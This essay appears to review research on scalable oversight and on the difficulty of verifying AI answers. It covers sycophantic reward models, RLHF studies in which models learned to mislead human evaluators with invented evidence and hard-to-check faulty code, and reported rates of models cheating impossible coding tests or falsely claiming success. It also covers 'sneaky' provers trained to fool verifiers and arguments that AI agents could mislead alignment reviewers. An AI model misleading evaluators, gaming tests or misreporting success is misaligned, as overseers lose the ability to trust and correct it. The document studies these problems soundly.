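Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake than to responses that correct it. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

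The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

These reward models may favour the wrong answer because raters like agreement, rather than because the answer is familiar to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that some raters may also share the user's misconception, which would be the mistake vos Savant's correspondents made.

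Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically prefer familiar text to equally valid but less typical text, and argue that this helps explain why models give less varied answers after training. In a summary of the work, they add that answers would become less varied even with a perfect reward model, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

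Some of this preference may be reasonable, because unusual text is often bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which making a model's output more random increased incoherence more than novelty. The paper's own result also complicates the account, because training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much the same models, acting as judges, favoured predictable writing. Familiar text is also different from a familiar answer, since an unfamiliar answer can be written in familiar language.

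### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small, with seven billion parameters each.

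For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same task, and the other was trained on general user votes from the Chatbot Arena website. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

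The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They could run the programs and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
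|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. (The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.) Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, so they had not become lazier. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently and invented more persuasive evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

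With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance. If the model was right about half the time, they accepted its wrong answers more often than its correct ones, so their approval was a reversed signal of correctness. But Wen and colleagues did not choose questions with surprising answers, so the reversal came from persuasive arguments. Their main measures also did not include how often evaluators rejected correct answers. The study is mainly about wrong answers becoming convincing, and it provides little evidence about whether training drives out correct answers that seem strange.

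### Criticism of the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to argue better.

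They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, supplying the full story and using a newer model, Llama 3.1, that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the shortened stories and the same newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not appear, so the choice of model or the reasoning step also mattered.

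According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considered the limited information a realistic part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. That is true of some rating work, but the original paper presents the setup as ordinary RLHF and does not mention these limits. The results are better read as showing what happens when neither the model nor the source of its reward can determine which answer is right.

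The programming result is better supported. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions but left the rest complete. It also capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, test the task-specific reward or repeat any of the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but question how strong the effect is in standard training.

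Other studies support parts of the original claim. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that assertive wording skewed the number of factual errors annotators noticed. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of top ratings to more than 80% but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. Neither result shows how often people accept wrong answers from current models.

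### Modelling what the rater believed

A developer who knew what evaluators believed could interpret their ratings differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it. Training on those ratings in the usual way would reward hovering in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could instead treat the same ratings as evidence that they value grasping.

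In Lang and Forré's theory, a rater judges behaviour by its features, each weighted by how much the rater values it. The true value of an answer is the sum of the weights of the features it has, while its rating is the sum of the weights of the features the rater believes it has. A rater may be unable to tell whether a feature is present. Lang and Forré's examples include the correctness of a mathematical proof.

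Suppose a rater scores answers to the Monty Hall problem by adding a weight for being correct and a weight for being familiar. The rater believes that 1/2 is both and rates it 1, and believes that 2/3 is neither and rates it 0. Even a developer who knows exactly what the rater believed can infer from these ratings only that the two weights add up to 1. The ratings fit a rater who cares only about correctness, for whom 2/3 is worth 1 because it is the correct answer, and equally well fit one who cares only about familiarity, for whom it is worth 0.

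Lang and Forré analyse this kind of ambiguity. It disappears when the rater's beliefs about the rated examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. In the invented case, one more unfamiliar answer that the rater can check and believes to be correct would resolve the ambiguity. If they rate it 1, the weight on correctness is 1 and the weight on familiarity is 0. The developer can then conclude that this rater would want the model to answer 2/3, although they rejected that answer.

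The theory requires the developer to know the rater's beliefs, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré therefore show that a broader model of beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and they have not tried this.

Even with a perfect model of beliefs, a developer could learn that raters value correct answers without learning which answers are correct. Something still has to recognise that 2/3 is right, and on hard questions that may have to be the AI system itself.

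### Approval of AI-produced safety research

The argument of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concerns a case where these errors could be very costly. Some researchers hope that AI agents will take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, argue that the agents could mislead their reviewers even if none of them intends to. The argument has five premises:

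1. Before deploying a new system, developers need a reliable estimate of the probability that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge with systematic errors. Examples are deciding whether an experiment reveals anything about real behaviour, and combining results that depend on the same assumptions.
3. Training agents to win human approval favours work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will be mostly ones that people miss.
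4. AI errors are harder to catch than human ones, because they may be of unfamiliar kinds, rest on arguments nobody can follow, or recur across many agents with the same training.
5. Other sciences correct their mistakes by trying again, but developers cannot safely deploy a dangerous system to find out whether their estimate was wrong.

If all five hold, an assessment could pass careful human review and still be badly wrong.

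The second premise is convincing where evidence overlaps. Suppose ten tests each miss a dangerous system 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, all ten miss it about 6 times in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is, the chance that all ten miss the system is at least 10%. Reviewers could check every test, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident.

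The third premise needs care because review can leave mostly hard-to-see errors while still reducing the total. If there are 100 errors, half of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and half of a kind they catch 20% of the time, review leaves 5 of the first kind and 40 of the second. For training to make things worse overall, it also has to produce new errors of the hard-to-see kind. Wen and colleagues' programming result is limited evidence that it can.

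Today's systems make errors when they cannot complete a task properly. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Their worry is about harder tasks, and it depends mostly on the fifth premise. If developers could find dangerous errors through small, recoverable failures, the other four premises would describe an ordinary quality-control problem.

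The paper focuses on false acceptance, but its fourth premise also implies false rejections. Reviewers may reject a sound safety argument that relies on concepts they do not recognise and accept a weaker one they can follow. Agents trained on their approval would then learn to offer the weaker kind.

### Rewards that do not depend on approval

Developers can avoid raters' errors when a computer can check the answer. They can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof with proof-checking software. A correct answer is then rewarded even if it looks strange. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program that learns from game results does not need a commentator to approve of a move like move 37.

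When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of a reward that imitated human ratings, the models were more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. But the reward that produced the misleading programs in the main programming experiment was also automatic. It only required a program to pass two easy tests. An automatic check removes the rater's bias towards the familiar, but it still rewards wrong answers that it fails to catch.

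Many of the tasks in alignment research have no such check. Some hope that training on a growing range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that lack one. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the success of current models supports this. Models write well, for instance, but ordinary human feedback may explain that, because people can judge writing reliably.

Another approach is to train only on tasks that people can judge and rely on the model to generalise to harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. This keeps reversed ratings out of the training data. But on tasks people judge well, the correct answer and the answer people approve of are nearly always the same, so a model could learn to aim for either, and nobody could tell which from the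 training data. The two answers differ mostly on the harder tasks, where nobody can mark the results.

Researchers can study this with the sandwiching design, in which experts mark the results. Bowkis and colleagues also propose using completed research projects whose outcomes are known to the researchers but too recent to be in the model's training data. To detect the loss of unfamiliar answers, researchers would have to include questions whose correct answers the raters tend to reject, and check whether the trained model still gives those answers.

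## The cost of verifying an answer

Experts can mark a model's results only if they have the time and resources to check them. The effort needed to check a given answer depends on who is checking, how sure they need to be, and what tools they have.

Someone who distrusts arguments about probability can check vos Savant's answer of 2/3 by playing the game repeatedly, switching every time, and counting the wins. They need about 90 rounds to tell 2/3 from 1/2 with a 5% chance of error, whichever is true, and about 180 rounds for a 1% chance. Playing those rounds by hand takes an afternoon, but someone who can program could run a million in seconds. Someone who can follow the three-row table of cases needs about a minute and ends up certain.

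Verifying an answer can cost far less than finding it. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Nearly two hundred years later, Lander and Parkin used a computer search to find that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm in a few minutes that both sides of 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ equal 61,917,364,224. Checking the equation doesn't show why the four numbers on the left work, so an answer can be easy to verify but hard to explain. Legibility is a separate property that belongs to a written solution, and this answer is easy to check without one.

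### Confirming and refuting

Lander and Parkin's equation refuted Euler's conjecture with one line of arithmetic. If the conjecture had been true, no number of examples would have confirmed it. That would have required a general proof, which might run to hundreds of pages. Claims that something exists are easier to prove than to refute. The same equation proves that four fifth powers can add up to a fifth power, but refuting that claim would have required a general proof.

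Refuting a proof or a program usually takes less work than confirming it. A reader who finds a fatal error on page 3 of a 100-page proof can stop there, but confirming the proof means checking all 100 pages. One failed test shows that a program is faulty, but passing tests does not show that it is right, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment found. A rater with ten minutes can therefore often catch a bad answer but can seldom confirm a long correct one, and has to judge the unchecked parts by how plausible they seem.

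Refuting an argument does not refute its conclusion. A proof with a sign error may still reach a true result, so a judge who finds the error should reject the proof but treat the claim as unresolved.

### When a check is worth the effort

Let q be a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, L_A the loss from a false acceptance, and L_R the loss from a false rejection. A judge who does not check will pick whichever verdict has the smaller expected loss. A conclusive check that costs k is then worth making if

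k < min[(1 − q) L_A, q L_R]

If either mistake would cost $100, the judge should spend the following amounts at most.

| Judge's estimate that the answer is correct | Verdict without a check | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Accept | $5 |
| 50% | Either | $50 |
| 5% | Reject | $5 |

Checking is worth most to a judge who is undecided. A judge who finds an unfamiliar answer very implausible sees little reason to check it, even when that estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 and checking costs $10. A judge who gives the answer a 5% chance of being correct expects checking to gain only $5, and so rejects the answer unchecked. If the source is right nine times in ten, that rejection carries an expected loss of $90.

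In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in roughly this way. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Earlier research had often found that explanations did not reduce people's acceptance of wrong AI answers, but in these studies they did when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that many explanations in earlier studies failed because they did not make checking easy enough.

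Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They add that in most decision tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, for example, highlighting the word "amazing" in a hotel review doesn't let anyone check whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel.

A maze is an easy case, though, because everyone knows how to check a route and can see roughly how long it will take. A judge checking an unfamiliar proof has to guess how much work the check will take before starting, and may guess wrong.

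Judges can also combine easy checks with more demanding ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system that chooses among several cheap AI verifiers. It accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and uses a conclusive check for scores in between. It also occasionally runs a conclusive check on answers it has already decided to accept or reject, to learn about its mistakes. Hajihashemi and Shen report better accuracy at lower cost than with any single cheap verifier on mathematics, logic and factual questions. Human judges could do the same, because those who never check the answers they reject will not discover which of them were correct. But the system needs a check that always gives the right answer, and there may be none for research problems.

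### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Another way to make verification easier is to change the solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems.

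The large model is the prover. The small one is the verifier, which gives each solution a score for how likely it is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call the prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including any from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

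In signal detection terms, completeness requires a hit rate of 1 on the helpful prover's solutions, and soundness requires a false-alarm rate of 0. Soundness is a stricter test than the usual false-alarm rate because it covers wrong answers designed to fool the judge. No real model meets either condition, so the researchers looked for a high hit rate and resistance to a limited set of attacks.

Training ran in rounds, each with two phases:

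1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an equal mix of both from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They then trained the prover against this verifier. An instruction told the prover to be either "helpful", which meant writing correct and convincing solutions, or "sneaky", which meant writing incorrect and convincing ones.

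The verifier thus encountered more deceptive mistakes in each round. The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem.

| Solution | Helpful prover, V′ above 0 | Sneaky prover, V′ above 0 | Either prover, V′ at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | V′ | −V′ | −1 |
| Incorrect | −V′ | V′ | −1 |

In the last column, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns the helpful prover no more than an incorrect one. This makes the solutions easier to check, but it also pushes the prover away from correct methods that the small verifier cannot follow. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

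Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

### How well people judged the solutions

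In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The researchers showed them a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, paid them for completing the work, and didn't tell them how they had done. Excluding four people who performed no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. The researchers tested the sneaky prover's solutions separately, in an earlier pilot with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit.

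| Source of the solutions | Contractors' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | Reliably told correct from incorrect |
| Model trained only for correct answers | Fell as training went on, and judgements became slower |
| Helpful prover | Rose over the rounds and ended level with the model before training |
| Sneaky prover (pilot) | Fairly high at first, then fell over the rounds |

The pilot is weak evidence because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning cannot, since it should have made people better at spotting errors in the later rounds. GPT-4's ratings of the same kind of solutions provide some support for the pilot's result. The worst part of each solution remained clearly flawed while the rest became sounder, which probably made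 the errors harder to find.

The model trained only for correct answers is the most worrying case, because developers commonly train models this way on problems with known answers. Nothing in its training encouraged readable writing except a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. It began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct. Contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

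Some of this decline may be due to length, since nobody can read a long solution properly in 45 seconds. Overall accuracy also combines the two kinds of error, so it does not show whether contractors mostly rejected correct solutions or accepted incorrect ones. A contractor who could not follow a solution to a grade-school problem could solve the problem instead, which limits the effort needed to check it, but people cannot do this with problems beyond their ability.

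### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports Kirchner and colleagues' figures as about 60% accuracy with the checkability training and 80% without it.

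Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easy to check, because the same text had to serve as the model's working and as its justification to a reader. They suggest letting one model work without any readability requirement and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A translator received the solver's work and had to write a checkable solution with the same final answer. As in the original game, a verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a sneaky translator had to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept. The researchers gave the sneaky translator the right answer so that it could give a different one. The solver and translators were Llama 2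 models with seven billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's. Translation probably accounts for only part of the gap between 22.3% and 57.0%. Kim and Lee's version of the original game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the low score.

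More importantly, Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They found the later translations shorter and more structured, but these could still be wrong, because the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is incorrect, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time. They note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both translators have the objective of misleading the verifier. A perfect verifier would reject those solutions, but human readers might accept more wrong solutions after translation than before. A test would need to show people the original and translated versions of the same correct and incorrect answers.

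### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Research mathematics has become the largest real-world case of people trying to verify AI answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems that mathematicians had set for AI systems. It warns that the correctness of such answers is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned credible-looking solutions to the problems, and that proper vetting would take days.

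On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its public product. Many of the papers run to over 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

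People take much longer to check these results than the model took to find them. If an expert could check each of the 372 main results in three working days, which is optimistic for a 100-page paper, one person would need about four and a half years to check them all. Many scalable oversight methods assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Zvi (2026) discusses the release in *New Math from OpenAI* and denies, in the heading, that judging is always easier.

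OpenAI released many of the results with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Results with a Lean proof at release | 127 of 372 |
| Main results with a Lean proof in later reports | About 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised the next day | 14 |

If both Lean figures count the same 372 results, OpenAI has since added about 30 formal proofs. One wrong sign led to the three withdrawals. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. Zvi notes that this group of papers had no Lean proofs. Revisions to the other 14 included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions.

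Reports disagree about who found the wrong sign. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. This matters because an audit that catches errors only after publication is more reassuring than no audit, though less reassuring than one that catches them before.

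Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn (0.4%), but this is little indication of how many are wrong, since hardly anyone could have read them in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

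Some experts would not have started checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. This is a sensible way to treat unsolicited proofs, but it means discarding any correct ones too.

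### What a formal proof settles

To formalise a result, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in the Lean language. Lean then checks that each step follows from the definitions and a small set of basic axioms. As with other automatic checks, the strangeness of the argument doesn't affect the result.

A reader still has to confirm that the proof has no gaps, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten earlier results with formal proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no such placeholders, and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. The reader must also check that the author has not added an axiom that assumes what needed proving. Software can easily run both checks.

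It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone formalises the Monty Hall problem but writes that the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. If the player picks door 1, the chance that the host opens door 3 is 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the two cases are equally likely and switching wins half the time. Lean would accept a proof of this, and the theorem would be true. It would seem to vindicate Sachs, because the only mistake is in the description of the host, who in the real puzzle knows where the car is.

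Rerunning the proof can't reveal this mistake, so a person has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, and compare them with the intended question. That is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, especially if the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians already use. For research on specialised objects, though, the author may have had to write new definitions, and only a few experts may be able to tell whether they are right.

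A Lean proof certifies the formal theorem, not the manuscript that comes with it. The written argument could contain errors or be unreadable even if the theorem is correct. Mathematicians would then know that the result is true without understanding why, much as Redmond could learn from KataGo that move 37 was good. Ken Ono, founding mathematician of the start-up Axiom, says in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that the company pairs proofs people can read with versions a machine can check.

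Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that formal checking also does not establish whether a result is new or important. A Lean proof is correct in a narrower sense than the one a journal referee has to judge.

### How much human effort remains

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of the work that people still have to do when AI systems carry out a task. The task consists of E separate decisions, and human effort H is

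H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) E

Here ν is the share of decisions that are "novel", meaning the AI cannot predict what the person wants and has to be told. The other three terms are the costs per decision of verifying the output, correcting it, and dividing up the task. Novelty in this sense is not the same as unfamiliarity to a judge. A person may know exactly what they want when the AI cannot predict it, and may be baffled by the answer to a routine request.

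In the model, better AI shrinks the terms in brackets, but doubling the task still doubles the effort unless all of them fall to zero. Liang accepts that this is largely an assumption, since every term grows with E by definition. One argument for it is that small errors add up. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. People therefore have to keep checking at regular intervals.

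Formal proof is one of the exceptions Liang allows. When a machine can check the output, human verification may take about the same effort however long the output is. The person still has to specify the task, because someone who can recognise a correct output may not know what to ask for. In mathematics, this means making sure that the formal statement matches the intended question.

Liang is inconsistent about how much effort automatic checking saves. Liang states that automatic checking does not reduce ν, but the formula in one of the paper's simulations reduces the novelty term. With 30% of decisions novel, making checking fully automatic in that simulation lowers effort per decision from 0.37 to 0.08, and 0.24 of the 0.29 reduction comes from the novelty term, which was supposed to stay fixed. Liang also chose the values for illustration rather than measuring them. Mathematicians working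 through OpenAI's manuscripts could supply measured values by recording how long they spend on the formal statements and on the proofs that have no Lean version.

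## Whether difficulty or cost can separate right answers from wrong ones

A mathematician who cannot check all of OpenAI's results might try to sort them by something easier to assess, such as how strange a result looks or how long it would take to check. Such a measure helps only if it differs between correct and wrong answers that are equally unfamiliar. If it only separates familiar answers from unfamiliar ones, the mathematician learns nothing new from it.

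### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes this test exact. The odds on an answer are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. When a judge finds an answer hard to explain, the odds should change as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(hard to explain | correct) / P(hard to explain | wrong)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the difficulty says nothing about correctness.

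Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, and a judge finds 30% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones hard to explain. The odds that a hard-to-explain answer is correct are then 4 × 0.3/0.6 = 2, or a probability of about 67%. Difficulty is evidence against an answer, but a judge who rejected every hard-to-explain answer from this source would be wrong about two times in three.

Even this evidence can disappear when the judge looks only at unfamiliar answers. The 1,000 invented answers below fit the same figures. The judge finds 10% of familiar answers and 60% of unfamiliar ones hard to explain, whether or not they are correct. For simplicity, all the wrong answers are unfamiliar.

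| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Correct and hard to explain | Wrong and hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 480 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 320 | 200 | 192 | 120 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 240 | 120 |

Of the 312 hard unfamiliar answers, 192 (62%) are correct, the same share as among all 520 unfamiliar answers. Hard answers make up 60% of both the correct and the wrong unfamiliar answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Difficulty predicts errors in the full set only because unfamiliar answers are both harder to explain and more often wrong. A researcher who tested difficulty on familiar and unfamiliar answers together would think it worked, but a judge who already knew that an answer was unfamiliar would learn nothing from it.

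A judge with two measures can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the measures are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones. In the example, where the odds start at 4, two independent measures with a ratio of 0.5 each would lower the odds to 1, or a 50% probability. But if both measures capture the same thing, as surprise and difficulty may, the odds should fall only to 2.

For a measure with many values, such as a rating from 1 to 7, researchers often report the AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the measure does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Under the usual assumption that the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of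 about 0.76.

### Surprise, time and failed attempts

The experiments on surprise described earlier did not compare correct and wrong answers that were equally unfamiliar, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from them. They do link surprise to confidence, which is discouraging because someone who is sure that switching doors in the Monty Hall problem wins with probability 1/2 will be surprised by 2/3, 3/5 and 3/4 alike, although only 2/3 is correct.

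Confidence is also a poor guide when a misconception is common. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked 33 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, though the capital is Harrisburg, and they were about as confident as those who said no.

The time a judge needs to explain an answer can also mislead, because people can explain a wrong answer quickly if they accept a bad explanation, as Sachs did. There is little direct evidence on this measure. In a general-knowledge quiz that Prelec and colleagues gave to 39 people, those who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right, but that was time spent answering, not explaining.

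Failed attempts to explain an answer can be informative if the judge can usually explain correct answers. If a judge has a chance s of explaining a correct answer on each independent attempt and never explains a wrong one, the likelihood ratio for correct versus wrong after five failures is (1 − s)⁵.

| Chance of explaining a correct answer on each attempt | Likelihood ratio after five failures | Probability that the answer is correct, starting from 80% |
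|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.17 | 40% |
| 2% | 0.90 | 78% |

The first judge has good reason to become doubtful and the second has almost none, although both have had the same experience. To use failed attempts properly, a judge needs to know s for answers as unfamiliar as the one being judged. An expert's success rate on ordinary problems in the field will usually be higher than that.

### Surprisal and verifier scores

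Developers can also measure how unexpected an answer is without asking a person. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the surprisal of an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely answers have higher surprisal. DeepMind's figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 gives a surprisal of about 13 bits. The recent KataGo network gives the move a weight of about 25%, which is a surprisal of about 2 bits. The move was as good in 2016 as it is now, so the difference comes entirely from the probability estimates.

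A related measure, used by Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, scores a model's text by its distance in meaning from the nearest text in the training data. They warn that nonsense easily scores as novel, so when they measured novelty on mathematics and other set tasks, they kept only answers that had already passed a test of correctness.

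Kawada and Kellis (2026) directly test surprisal in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a study of what language models do with answers suggested by a user or a tool such as a calculator. In the arithmetic part, they recorded how probable nine models considered various answers before any suggestion, then compared the correct answer with the wrong answer that each model gave most often. The wrong answer was more probable on 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model, and the median gap ranged from about 18-fold to about 15,000-fold.

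This is the hardest comparison for surprisal, because a model's most frequent mistake is by definition a likely output. Other wrong answers had much higher average surprisal, at 8.4 to 17.1 natural-log units against 0.5 to 2.8 for the typical mistakes. Surprisal can therefore help to expose errors that a model rarely makes, but it tends to miss the model's typical mistakes. Developers who use one model to screen the output of a similar one mostly face these typical mistakes.

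Kawada and Kellis also used the same nine models as verifiers and measured how well the models' scores separated the correct result of a sum from seven wrong values.

| Models | AUC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the nine | 0.56–0.59 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-31B | 0.73–0.74 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters | 0.88–0.93 | 1.7–2.1 |

The best three pass the test easily, at least on arithmetic. But the researchers constructed the seven wrong values, and a verifier may do worse on mistakes it would make itself. When Gemma-4-31B was given suggestions while solving problems, it accepted its own most frequent wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers of similar size.

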